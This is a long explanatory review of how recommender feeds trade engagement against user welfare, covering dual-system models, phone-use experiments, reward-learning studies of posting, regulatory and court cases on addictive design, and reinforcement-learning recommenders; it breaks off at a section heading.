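If average sessions grow from five items to nine, utility may have fallen or risen. If the platform raised *p* from 0 to 0.8, utility fell from 5 to 1. If it kept *p* at 0 and raised *q* from 0.8 to 8/9 by finding content that holds system 2's interest for longer, utility rose from 5 to 9.

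More detailed records of session length would not always reveal how much utility users get. Swapping the values of *p* and *q* leaves the distribution of lengths unchanged, as long as the user still comes, and the formula for length does not include *v*. For example, content with *v* = 2, *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.8 gives the user a utility of 4, while content with *v* = 3.5, *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5 produces the same distribution of session lengths but a utility of only 1.

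Engagement is nevertheless a good guide to utility under some conditions. If *p* is zero and *v* is fixed, utility is session length multiplied by *v* − *W*. More generally, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Moreishness can even raise utility when the content that appeals to system 1 is also better. Suppose *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 then increases both length and utility from 5 to 6. At *p* = 0.8 the session has grown to 9 items but utility has fallen to 4.2, and just below *p* = 0.9 the user is about to quit.

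The two measures can also diverge without any lapse of self-control. A viewer may watch ten long instructional videos when one short video would have answered the question. If *p* is 0 and *q* rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while *v* falls from 2 to 1.4, the session doubles from 5 to 10 items, but utility falls from 5 to 4.

A platform can learn more by looking at what happens outside the session. If sessions lengthen while fewer people open the app, moreishness is a likely cause. If many people leave at a break, the platform can also infer that system 1 was keeping them there. Whether breaks help users depends on *p*. Suppose one item in ten is a break that has no value, never appeals to system 1 and never satisfies system 2's interest. When *p* is 0.8, these breaks shorten the average session from 9 items to 8.1 and raise utility from 1 to 1.9. When *p* is 0, they lower utility from 5 to 4.4, because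 the user didn't need them. The Chinese platform's bedtime reminders were poor breaks because they featured celebrities whom viewers wanted to see more of.

The number of options on the screen matters for a similar reason. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of attracting system 1, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will. More options also make it likelier that system 2 finds something good, so the best number balances the two effects. In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, the number of options that maximised engagement tended to be higher than the number that was best for the user, although they also constructed a case where it was lower.

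### What it takes to retrain the feed

Some users know all this and try to train the algorithm, as the Xiaohongshu and Douyin users did by skipping quickly past posts they disliked. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when that effort is worthwhile. In this model, system 2 decides whether to start an item, and system 1 determines how long the user stays with it. The algorithm learns which items each type of user accepts, then recommends whatever it predicts will keep them longest.

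Suppose a tempting clip holds a viewer for ten minutes on average and a more rewarding one for four. If the viewer always accepts the rewarding clips, the algorithm gets more watch time by offering tempting ones until the viewer accepts fewer than 40% of them (four divided by ten). Each time the viewer refuses, they miss a clip they would have got something out of. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only for a viewer who looks far enough ahead, and a less patient viewer ends up with a feed of tempting clips.

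Shirali also proves that a signal that takes a little effort can greatly reduce the patience required. An extra click on a button is enough, even if the button brings no direct benefit, because it lets the viewer object without giving up the clip. "Not interested" buttons may work partly in this way. The result assumes that the algorithm interprets users' strategies perfectly, which is generous for any real recommender.

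### Paying people to use their phones less

These models show what self-control problems could do to a feed, but not how common those problems are. The best-known attempt to measure them is *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). The study recruited about 2,000 American adults in spring 2020 through Facebook and Instagram adverts that didn't mention phone use. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. *Digital Addiction* describes the total as social media use, although it includes all web browsing.

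In this model, temptation is an extra reward that exists only in the moment. When planning ahead, a person values *x* hours of use at *u*(*x*). When the time comes, the person chooses as if the value were *u*(*x*) + *γx*, where *γ* is the strength of temptation. If each additional hour is worth *h* less than the one before, and habit has no effect, temptation adds *γ*/*h* hours to what the person would have chosen in advance. The experiment had one treatment that helps to measure *h* and another that is meant to remove *γ*.

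The first was a three-week bonus that paid a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use. They used the apps 56 minutes (39%) less per day than the control group. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. This persistence is evidence of habit formation, in which use today raises demand for use tomorrow.

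The second treatment let a separately randomised 60% of participants set daily time limits for each app. Any change took effect the next day, and most people couldn't override a limit immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet 78% set binding ones and kept using them into the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. If a price of $2.50 an hour cuts use by 56 minutes and removing temptation cuts it by 22, then temptation is roughly as strong as a subsidy of one dollar an hour, though this estimate ignores habit.

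Other results suggest that people partly understood their problem. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. When choosing between the bonus and a fixed payment, 24% said they valued the bonus more because they wanted an incentive to cut down. But the control group kept underestimating its future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the surveys reminded people of their recent totals. Participants were therefore mostly sophisticated and slightly naive, fairly close to what Kleinberg and colleagues assume.

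Allcott and colleagues' most quoted finding is that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than double the 22-minute reduction they observed when people could set limits on their use, because their model adds the long-run effect of habit, in which using less today reduces demand tomorrow. The 48-minute estimate depends on assumptions about the shape of demand and how quickly habits fade. The 22 minutes come directly from a randomised comparison, but the surveys walked people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, so simply adding the feature to a settings menu would probably have reduced use by less.

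*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy paper on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. The participants were volunteers, and the estimated effect of self-control problems grew when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the American population. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread across the major platforms, so the figures may not apply to today's feeds.

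Using the apps less improved people's well-being only modestly. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, and the effect of the limits was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, anxiety or depression. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. They compare this with estimates that a single platform provides its users with between $50 billion and more than $300 billion in value a year, so people can overuse a product and still be much better off with it.

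People might have another reason to say they use social media too much. The policy paper cites Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2025), who found that some users would prefer a platform not to exist but stay because everyone else is there. These users think they are making the right choice, given what others do. This may explain part of the discontent in surveys, but it doesn't easily explain why participants paid for limits on their own phones while their friends kept posting.

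The policy paper also proposes a way to tell addictive features from merely engaging ones. Both kinds increase time spent, but people choosing in advance would reject an addictive feature, even though they use it in the moment, and would want more of an engaging one. In March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million in damages. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and Allcott and colleagues say that courts and regulators need more research on the distinction between addictive and engaging features.

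### Regret and lost time

In the Kleinberg model, the user wants to watch 1/(1 − *q*) items and watches *p*/(1 − *p*) more. A platform could therefore estimate *p* by asking users how many items they had meant to watch. If they meant to watch five and watched nine, *p*/(1 − *p*) is four, so *p* is 0.8.

Regret seems to track this excess more closely than session length. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), which used phone logs and wearable sensors to predict which sessions people would regret, found that the gap between intended and actual use predicted regret about twice as strongly as duration did, with coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36. With the gap included, the coefficient for duration fell to 0.18. Some participants knew they were overrunning and couldn't stop, which is roughly what happens in the model's second phase. Others noticed only afterwards how much time had gone. The model doesn't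 cover that experience, because it assumes that system 2 always knows when it wants to stop.

What people do in an app matters as well. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) analysed 34,000 smartphone screenshots and found that people strongly regretted reading other users' comments, which took up most of Reddit users' time. After the researchers accounted for intended use, time spent and activity, the choice of app had no statistically significant effect on regret, though the result was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.058). This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' view that moreishness varies by type of content, and that a platform shouldn't treat everything it offers as equally compulsive.

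People with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) often describe losing track of time in this way. *r/ADHD* (2026), a study of posts in a Reddit community about the condition, found accounts of scrolling, watching and gaming for hours with no clear purpose or stopping point. Members mostly blamed their state of mind rather than the device. They had trouble starting tasks that weren't urgent, and scrolling gave them temporary relief from feeling overwhelmed. Because the study covers only people who chose to post there, it can't show how much more often people with ADHD lose track of time this way than people without it.

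One member described opening Twitter, Facebook, YouTube or Reddit "almost instinctively", closing it when they noticed, and then opening another tab. If people often behave like this, the Kleinberg model is wrong that system 2 alone decides whether to open the app. Instagram's team tunes its ranking mainly to increase the number of visits, and such behavior would also weaken the case for doing so. In the model, a visit is better evidence of value than a long session because system 2 has approved it, which isn't true of a reflexive visit.

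### Algorithms trained on hurried choices

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that recommenders favour system 1 even when nobody intends it. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent than considered judgements, so they are easier to predict, and an algorithm trained to predict accurately will learn mostly from them. The paper does not test this theory.

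Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested a related idea about prejudice. They start from the same logistic formula that engineers use to predict clicks, and add a penalty for content from people outside the user's own group:

$$P(\text{click}) = \frac{e^{u(1-bg)}}{1+e^{u(1-bg)}}$$

Here *u* is how much the user would value the item, *g* is 1 if it comes from someone outside the user's group and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the strength of the bias, which is expected to be larger when people choose quickly. An item with *u* = 1 has a 73% chance of a click when it comes from the user's own group. If *b* is 0.4, the same item from an outsider has a 65% chance. An algorithm that learns from clicks will rank the outsider's item lower, although the user would value both equally.

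In the first experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a selection of 42. A stranger recommended each film, under a randomly assigned name that suggested a race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and a slow clock. Others had five minutes, a warning that this wasn't long, and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Participants in the 15-minute group were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, and those in the five-minute group were 3.1 points more likely.

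The researchers then trained one algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same held-out users. The algorithm trained on hurried choices placed own-group recommendations 2.7 positions higher than the others, while the other algorithm placed them about one position higher.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, gives more ambiguous support. The algorithms again differed in the expected direction (3.3 positions against 1.9). But the men showed no statistically significant bias in either condition, and the estimate was slightly smaller when they were rushed (0.5 points against 0.8). Agan and colleagues point out that an algorithm averages over many choices, which removes noise and can make a small bias visible. That explains how an algorithm can show a bias that is hard to detect in its training data, but it doesn't show that hurrying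 made these men more biased. Agan (2025) has since registered another online experiment on the question, also titled *Automating Automaticity*.

The same team looked for the pattern on Facebook. Interviewers watched 662 American users open their News Feeds and asked how much they wanted to see each post by a person among the first 60 posts. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, the feed ranked those from friends of the user's own race higher. The team detected no such bias in People You May Know, which suggests new friends. A separate survey found that people use this feature more deliberately than the feed. The team found the same difference between the two systems in India, where it tested for bias between Hindus and Muslims. The researchers acknowledge that the systems differ in many other ways, so the audit is consistent with the theory but does not show that haste caused the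 bias.

### Which self should count

Psychologists have long disputed whether the mind contains two systems. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that the supposed marks of automatic thought, such as being fast, unconscious and unintended, often occur separately. Kleinberg and colleagues avoid much of this dispute. They say they chose the labels "for evocativeness", and that their model draws more on economists' work on inconsistency over time than on psychological theories of two systems.

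Modellers also disagree about what each system does. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, system 1 keeps the session going from one item to the next, while in Shirali's it determines how long a person stays with an item. In *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), system 1 picks among options with probabilities proportional to their attractiveness, a rule closely related to the logit model. Other researchers use this kind of formula to infer what people prefer, but the paper uses it to describe impulse. None of this refutes the models, since Laibson's equation produces broken plans even with a single decision-maker, but it does mean that nobody can tell from looking at the brain which clicks belong to which system.

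The harder objection is that treating system 2's preferences as the real ones is a value judgment. Kleinberg and colleagues make this choice while acknowledging that a person could be described as having two inconsistent sets of preferences. They argue that people often regret the time they spend on platforms, and that a guest who keeps eating chips would approve of the host taking the bowl away. System 2 also considers the whole session, including the part that system 1 controls, while system 1 reacts only to the current item. Allcott and colleagues provide evidence that people act on their long-term preferences when they get the chance, by setting limits and giving up money to keep those limits.

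The model gives no weight to the user's enjoyment of unwanted items, and this choice has a large effect on the results. In the worked example with *p* = 0.8, the four unwanted items lower the user's utility by 4, to 1, though the user may well enjoy them at the time. If that enjoyment were worth half a unit per item, the session's utility would be 3, and if it were worth a full unit per item, moreishness would do no harm.

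Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) object that economists who correct people's choices in this way imagine a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology offers no evidence that such an agent exists. People can also regret the planner's choices. Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan (2006) found that as time passes, people increasingly regret having chosen work over pleasure. Agan and colleagues, more cautious than most, call system 2's decisions "preferences" for convenience and say there is no way to know for certain what someone truly prefers.

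The dispute matters more for some remedies than for others. A recommender that demotes gossip because system 2 supposedly disapproves settles the dispute for the user, while an optional time limit lets the user decide whether there is a problem. Some participants in the phone experiment could extend a limit after waiting two minutes, if they still wanted to watch. Allcott and colleagues are now studying whether a delay that short is enough for temptation to pass.

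## Reinforcement and habit as explanations of what users do

Models of self-control assume a user who is already tempted. They represent the size of the temptation with a parameter, such as *p* or *γ*, but don't explain how it arose. Behavioural psychologists have long explained it by saying that people repeat actions that were rewarded before. Journalists, regulators and lawyers now use this idea to explain why people can't put their phones down.

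### Operant conditioning and reward schedules

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes with latches and timed their escapes. The cats got faster with practice. Thorndike concluded that when an action brings an animal something satisfying, the animal becomes more likely to repeat it in the same situation. This principle is known as the law of effect. From the 1930s B. F. Skinner studied the same process in a chamber, known as the Skinner box, where a rat could press a lever whenever it liked and sometimes received food. Skinner used the term operant conditioning for learning in which the consequences of an action change how often the animal does it.

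The rule that decides which presses earn food is a reward schedule. Charles Ferster and Skinner described the main ones in 1957:

| Schedule | When a response earns a reward | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | After a set number of responses | Fast, with a pause after each reward |
| Variable ratio | After a number of responses that varies around an average | Fast and steady |
| Fixed interval | At the first response after a set time | Slow at first, then faster as the time approaches |
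| Variable interval | At the first response after a time that varies around an average | Moderate and steady |

Pressing faster brings more food on a ratio schedule but hardly any more on an interval schedule, where food becomes available only as time passes. A slot machine pays out on something close to a variable-ratio schedule, since any pull might win. Animals rewarded only occasionally also tend to persist longer once the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time.

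In 1970 Richard Herrnstein put numbers on the law of effect. In Herrnstein's equation, the quantitative law of effect, the response rate *B* depends on the reward rate *R*:

$$B = \frac{kR}{R + R_e}$$

Here *k* is the fastest rate the animal can manage and *R<sub>e</sub>* is the reward available from everything else it could be doing. Suppose *k* is 60 presses a minute and *R<sub>e</sub>* is equivalent to 20 rewards an hour. An animal that earns 20 rewards an hour from the lever presses 30 times a minute. Tripling the rewards to 60 raises the rate only to 45, and tripling them again to 180 raises it to 54. The animal also presses less if its alternatives improve, even when the lever's rewards stay the same.

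### The claim that social media is a Skinner box

Euronews' *Is social media addictive by design and can you beat the algorithm* (2026) gives two common versions of the claim that rewards keep people using social media. Natasha Schüll of New York University compares platforms to slot machines because both deliver unpredictable rewards and rapid feedback. Christian Montag of the University of Macau says that a like feels good, so people post again to get the same feeling, which can become a habit.

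These versions can describe different behaviours. Posting can be treated as the lever press and likes as the food, or swiping as the lever press and an enjoyable clip as the food. Scrolling looks more like a variable-ratio schedule, since every swipe might bring up something good. Checking for likes looks more like a variable-interval schedule, because likes arrive whether or not the user checks, and ten checks in a minute will find few more than one would.

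DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* also compares feeds to slot machines, and argues that people keep going because they don't know whether or when a reward will come. No public evidence supports the stronger claim that companies deliberately set the odds, as a casino does, by running a feed on a calibrated variable-ratio schedule. Meta and X describe systems that rank posts mainly by predicted response, and neither describes a step that holds back good posts to make rewards unpredictable.

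A feed could still have a similar effect by accident, since a recommender whose predictions are often wrong will show good clips at unpredictable moments. But if unpredictability were the main attraction, a platform could gain by making its predictions slightly worse. Companies spend heavily on making them better, which suggests that the number of good clips matters more to engagement than their unpredictability.

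### From likes to the timing of the next post

Researchers have tested the claim most thoroughly for posting, because posts and likes leave a public record. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) compared posting to an animal pressing a lever and tried to predict how long a user would wait between posts. They used Yael Niv and colleagues' (2007) theory of how hard rats work for food. In that theory, acting quickly takes effort, but acting slowly means missing rewards, so the rat should act sooner when rewards are more plentiful.

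Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, use a simpler version of this theory, which takes three steps:

$$\delta_t = R_t - \hat{R}_t$$

$$\hat{R}_{t+1} = \hat{R}_t + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

$$\text{average wait} = \frac{C}{\hat{R}_{t+1}}$$

A post receives *R<sub>t</sub>* likes, the user expected *R̂<sub>t</sub>*, and the difference, *δ<sub>t</sub>*, is the prediction error. The learning rate *α* sets how far one prediction error shifts the user's expectation, and *C* reflects how hard the user finds it to post often. The last step follows from weighing likes against effort. If a post made after a wait of *τ* days requires effort *C*/*τ*, the user's net reward per day is (*R* − *C*/*τ*)/*τ*, which is highest when the wait is proportional to *C*/*R*.

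In a simplified example, a user expects 10 likes, with *α* at 0.25 and *C* at 20, and so waits two days on average. A post gets 20 likes, so the prediction error is 10, the expectation rises to 12.5 and the average wait falls to 1.6 days. If the next post gets only 5 likes, the expectation drops to about 10.6 and the average wait rises to nearly 1.9 days. In the full model each wait is a random draw around the average, so this user might post again after an hour or a week. Researchers therefore need many posts to detect the pattern.

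Lindström and colleagues' own model also lets the user learn from changes in timing. Its prediction error subtracts the cost of effort and the cost of lost time from the likes received:

$$\delta_t = R_t - \frac{C}{\tau_t} - \bar{R}_t\,\tau_t$$

*R̄<sub>t</sub>* is the net reward per day that the user has come to expect. If the user waited longer than last time, the model lengthens later waits when the result was better than expected and shortens them when it was worse.

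### A million posts and an experiment

Lindström and colleagues fitted this model to over a million posts by 4,168 people. About half were Instagram users who had entered a photography contest in 2014, and the rest posted pictures on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. The researchers included the forums because people there have less reason to buy fake likes or post for money.

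The model described about 70% of the Instagram users better than a model in which each person posts at a steady average rate regardless of likes. On Instagram, the average wait between posts was about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter when a user's estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, the wait was 8% to 18% shorter. In all four datasets, Herrnstein's curve fitted the relationship between likes and posting rates better than a straight line did.

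The 70% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the rival model was so simple. It could not account for a person who posts more each summer or gradually loses interest. Users also differed a lot. Of the four groups into which they were sorted by their fitted parameters, one barely responded to likes, and the no-learning model described its members much better.

Records like these can't fully separate the effect of likes from whatever else changes at the same time. Someone on an exciting trip may post more often and also get more likes, without the likes causing the posts. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute online session. Each post received a random number of likes, from 0 to 9 in one half of the session and from 10 to 19 in the other, and the order of the halves varied between participants.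 People waited 10.9% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes, with a wide margin of error from about 2% to about 20%. The experiment shows that likes can cause people to post sooner, but not how strongly they do so over months and among friends.

### Adolescents and adults

Many worries about likes concern teenagers. In *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) fitted Lindström's model to 1.7 million Instagram posts by 7,718 adolescents and 8,895 adults in their thirties. Earlier researchers had estimated the users' ages from profiles and tags. The adolescents' average learning rate was 44% higher. The estimated effort of posting was about the same for both groups, which counts against the idea that young people respond more readily because posting is easier for them.

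The effect behind the 44% was small, at 0.08 standard deviations. If learning rates followed a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen adolescent would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen adult about 52% of the time. A higher learning rate also doesn't mean more posting. The adolescents got about twice as many likes per post as the adults but waited longer between posts, 2.2 days compared with 1.3. Someone with a high learning rate also loses interest faster when the likes stop coming.

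The estimates of individual learning rates are rough. When da Silva Pinho and colleagues simulated users with known learning rates and then fitted the model to the simulated posts, the estimated rates correlated only 0.18 with the true ones. The method recovered the difference between the two simulated groups, so it can be used to compare large populations. But it would be poor at identifying whether a particular teenager is unusually sensitive to likes.

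The team also ran an experiment on mood with 92 adolescents and 102 adults. Participants posted memes for seven minutes and received many likes, then posted for another seven and received few. Mood, on a scale from 1 to 100, fell by about 6 points among the adolescents and by about 3 among the adults. Everyone went through the two halves in the same order, so the adolescents may have got bored sooner. The team also detected no difference between the groups in how the drop in likes affected posting speed, although the Instagram analysis gives reason to expect one.

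### Adding habit to the model

An action that began as a way to get a reward can outlast the reward. In experiments that Anthony Dickinson reviewed in 1985, rats with a lot of practice kept pressing a lever for food even after experimenters had paired the food with illness, while rats with less practice cut back. David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues (2011) found a similar pattern in a cinema, where people with a strong popcorn habit ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh. Psychologists don't agree on how easily people form such habits. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce the rats' pattern in people through extra training.

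Turner and colleagues built habit into their model of posting as plain repetition. The habitual part ignores likes and keeps a running average, *H*, of how long the user has waited in the past:

$$H_{t+1} = H_t + \alpha_A(\tau_t - H_t)$$

The average wait is then a mixture of the two parts, in which *ω* is the weight on habit:

$$\text{average wait} = \omega H + (1-\omega)\frac{C}{\hat{R}}$$

In the earlier example, the successful post cut the wait from 2 days to 1.6. If the user's habit is to wait 2 days and *ω* is 0.5, the wait falls only to 1.8 days. If *ω* is 0.9, it falls to 1.96 days, so the extra likes make almost no difference.

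The researchers compared seven models on the posts of 2,696 Twitter users:

| Model | What sets the wait between posts |
|---|---|
| Fixed policy | A constant average |
| Changing policy | An average that drifts over time |
| Habit | The user's own recent waits |
| Reward learning | Recent likes |
| Reward learning, two rates | Recent likes, with different learning from good and bad surprises |
| Hybrid | Recent waits and recent likes |
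| Hybrid, two rates | Recent waits and likes, with different learning from good and bad surprises |

The researchers explored data from 1,138 users, preregistered their analysis, and then repeated it on the other 1,558. A hybrid model fitted best in both samples. The version with two learning rates fitted best in the first and the simpler version in the second, so there is little evidence that people learn more from good surprises than from bad ones. The result held when they counted retweets instead of likes, and both hybrids fitted better than Lindström's model.

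A model comparison shows only which candidate fits best, so the team also looked for direct evidence of reward learning. If users learn from likes, they should wait less time before posting again after a post that does better than usual. They did, but when likes were one standard deviation above expectation, the wait shortened by only 0.031 standard deviations. Simulated users with no reward learning did not show this pattern. The pattern was about a third as strong in users simulated with the simpler hybrid as in real users, so this best-fitting model seems to understate how much people respond to likes.

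Part of this pattern could have another cause. If followers are keener to like a post after a long silence, long waits will tend to bring extra likes. The next wait will then usually be shorter simply because the last one was unusually long. Turner and colleagues' model assumes that likes don't depend on the wait, which they say is unlikely to be true in practice. Lindström's experiment avoids the problem because it assigned likes at random.

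People who posted more often had higher habit weights and steadier long-run posting rates, as the researchers predicted. These relationships were reliable but weak. Habit weight accounted for about 1% of the variation in how often people posted, and steadiness for about 6%. Frequent posters did not have a lower overall learning rate for likes, though in the model with two learning rates they reacted less to disappointing posts. Habit weights were slightly higher in older users than in younger ones, and in men than in women.

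"Habit" here means only that a person's waits between posts resemble their earlier waits. A journalist who tweets every morning for work would score as habitual, and so would a fan who posts throughout a football season. The model can't measure whether either would like to stop, which is what most people want to know when they ask about habits.

The team found no link between wellbeing and habit weight, learning from likes, or steadiness of posting. Curved relationships appeared in the exploratory sample but not in the second sample, which the researchers had held back for testing. The questionnaire mainly measures happiness and tracks negative feelings less closely, so the study doesn't rule out a link with anxiety or depression. The participants were also visitors to a website about happiness who volunteered their Twitter names, and the analysis kept only those with at least 80 posts in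 a year.

Likes are the only reward in all these models, except in the check that used retweets. People also post to get replies, sell things, win arguments or keep in touch. Half of the Twitter users in the second sample averaged about one like or fewer per post, so likes are unlikely to be the main reason they kept posting.

The largest gap is that none of these studies models scrolling, which is how most people spend most of their time in a feed. Turner and colleagues suggest applying their model to scrolling in future research, which would require a measure of how rewarding each clip was. Watch time is the obvious candidate, but people can keep watching things they don't value, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows.

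### Dopamine and addiction

Dopamine is a chemical that brain cells use to signal to each other. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine cells in monkeys that were learning to expect juice. The cells fired more when juice came as a surprise, hardly reacted when it arrived as expected, and went quiet when it failed to arrive. Their firing therefore resembled the prediction error *δ* more than it resembled pleasure. If likes work the same way, a like that the user fully expected should produce little or no response, although popular accounts often say that each like gives the user a hit of dopamine.

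None of the studies of posting measured dopamine. Lindström and colleagues say their behavioural results can't establish what happens in the brain. In an exploratory study, da Silva Pinho and colleagues scanned young adults and found that the volumes of several brain regions, including the amygdala, helped to predict their learning rates. But little can be inferred about brain chemistry from volume, and the learning rates are rough estimates. There is even less evidence about scrolling. In EUfactcheck's *Mostly true*, the researcher Isabel Brandhorst says no study has yet examined the neurological effects of infinite scroll on its own.

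Reward learning is a broader idea than addiction. A person who returns to a bakery because the bread was good has learned from a reward but isn't addicted. Addiction usually means that someone has lost control and carries on despite serious harm. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gambling disorder and gaming disorder, but has no separate diagnosis for social media use. Lindström and colleagues state that their data don't show whether heavy use is addictive. The experiment in which people set binding limits on their own phone use is better evidence of a self-control problem, because it compared what they did with what they had chosen in advance.

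### What regulators and courts have made of it

The European Commission uses the language of both reward and habit in its case against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In preliminary findings in early 2026, it objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. PC Gamer's *EU regulators say that TikTok has an addictive design* quotes the Commission's argument that TikTok keeps "rewarding" users with new content, which feeds the urge to scroll and puts the brain into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them, according to PC Gamer's *The EU declares TikTok's infinite scroll and highly personalised recommender system*.

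The Commission's argument is about scrolling, so the studies of likes and posting support it only by analogy. In November the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, published a broader review, *Addictive online design* (2026). It covers the business model behind such designs, the psychological mechanisms that make them work, and the evidence on policy measures, including gaps and points of debate. It treats problematic use as a possible result of these designs, which is more cautious than making it part of their definition.

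American courts have had to decide whether such designs harmed particular people. A 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley brought the Los Angeles case that Meta and Google, YouTube's owner, lost in March. She said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. Half of the jury's award was punitive damages (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) describes the verdict as the first in which a US jury found major social media companies liable for addictive design.

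YouTube argued that it is a video service, not social media. Both companies also relied on Section 230, a 1996 American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay, which the companies had designed themselves.

Both the companies and the plaintiffs can use operant conditioning to support their case. The companies can say that the real reward is content that other people made, since autoplay would hold nobody's attention if the videos were dull. The plaintiffs can answer that the way a platform delivers content has its own effect, because Skinner's rats worked at very different rates for identical food depending on the reward schedule. The jury found for the plaintiff, but its verdict concerned one person's injuries and did not establish how feeds affect people in general.

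In June the judge refused to order a new trial, and in July both companies appealed. A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection in the autumn. Meta settled first (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and then Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled with two plaintiffs (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

A much larger case had already ended in August, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that the deal cut short a federal trial in which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun to defend the company's record on child safety. Meta also agreed to a hard cap on children's daily time, no push notifications during weekday school hours, and limits on features that encourage social comparison,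 such as like counts.

Limits on like counts weaken a reward, while the ban on notifications removes a cue. Turner and colleagues suggest that when people act mainly from habit, changing the rewards may affect their behavior less than changing the interface. If that also holds for teenagers, the ban on notifications may affect the most habitual users more than the limits on like counts do.

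## Recommenders that learn by reinforcement from users' responses

The studies of posting modelled the user as a learner rewarded by likes. Engineers also use this mathematics to build recommenders that learn, with the user's responses as the reward. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) built such a system for Kuaishou. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, they describe the recommender as the agent and write that "users serve as the environments".

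### Recommendation as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of a series of choices in which each choice affects what happens next. In a video app it has six parts:

| Part | In a video app |
|---|---|
| State, *s* | A summary of the user's history, with details such as age and device |
| Action, *a* | The video or list of videos to show |
| Reward, *r* | A number calculated from the user's response, such as minutes watched |
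| Transition probabilities, *P* | The chance of each possible next state, given the current state and action |
| Discount factor, *γ* | A number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count |
| Policy, *π* | The rule for choosing an action in each state |

The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards:

$$J(\pi) = E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

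If *γ* is 0.9, a minute watched now counts as 1, a minute at the next step as 0.9, and a minute at the step after that as 0.81. If *γ* is 0, only the immediate response counts, as in a feed ranked by predicted clicks. The formula looks like Laibson's, but his *δ* describes how a person weighs the future, while engineers choose *γ*.

Suppose an app shows a user one clip today and, if the user returns, another tomorrow. Each click earns a reward of 1. A gossip clip has a 50% chance of a click today and a 20% chance of bringing the user back. A cooking lesson has a 30% chance of a click and an 80% chance of bringing them back. Nothing follows tomorrow's clip, so the app will then show gossip, which is worth 0.5. With *γ* at 0.9, the two choices for today are worth:

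- gossip: 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.59
- cooking: 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.66

The cooking lesson scores higher although fewer people click on it. If the engineers had set *γ* below two thirds, gossip would have scored higher. The calculation also leaves out why people return. A clip that ended on a cliffhanger could have the same numbers as the lesson. A system that optimizes for future rewards may even increase them by changing what its users want.

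In practice nobody knows these probabilities, so the software has to learn from records of what it showed and what users did. Value-based methods estimate the long-run worth of each action, known as its Q-value:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

*V*(*s′*) is the system's estimate of the total reward from the next state onwards. Policy-based methods skip this estimate and adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely when large rewards followed it. REINFORCE is the classic policy-based algorithm.

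### Two YouTube systems from 2019

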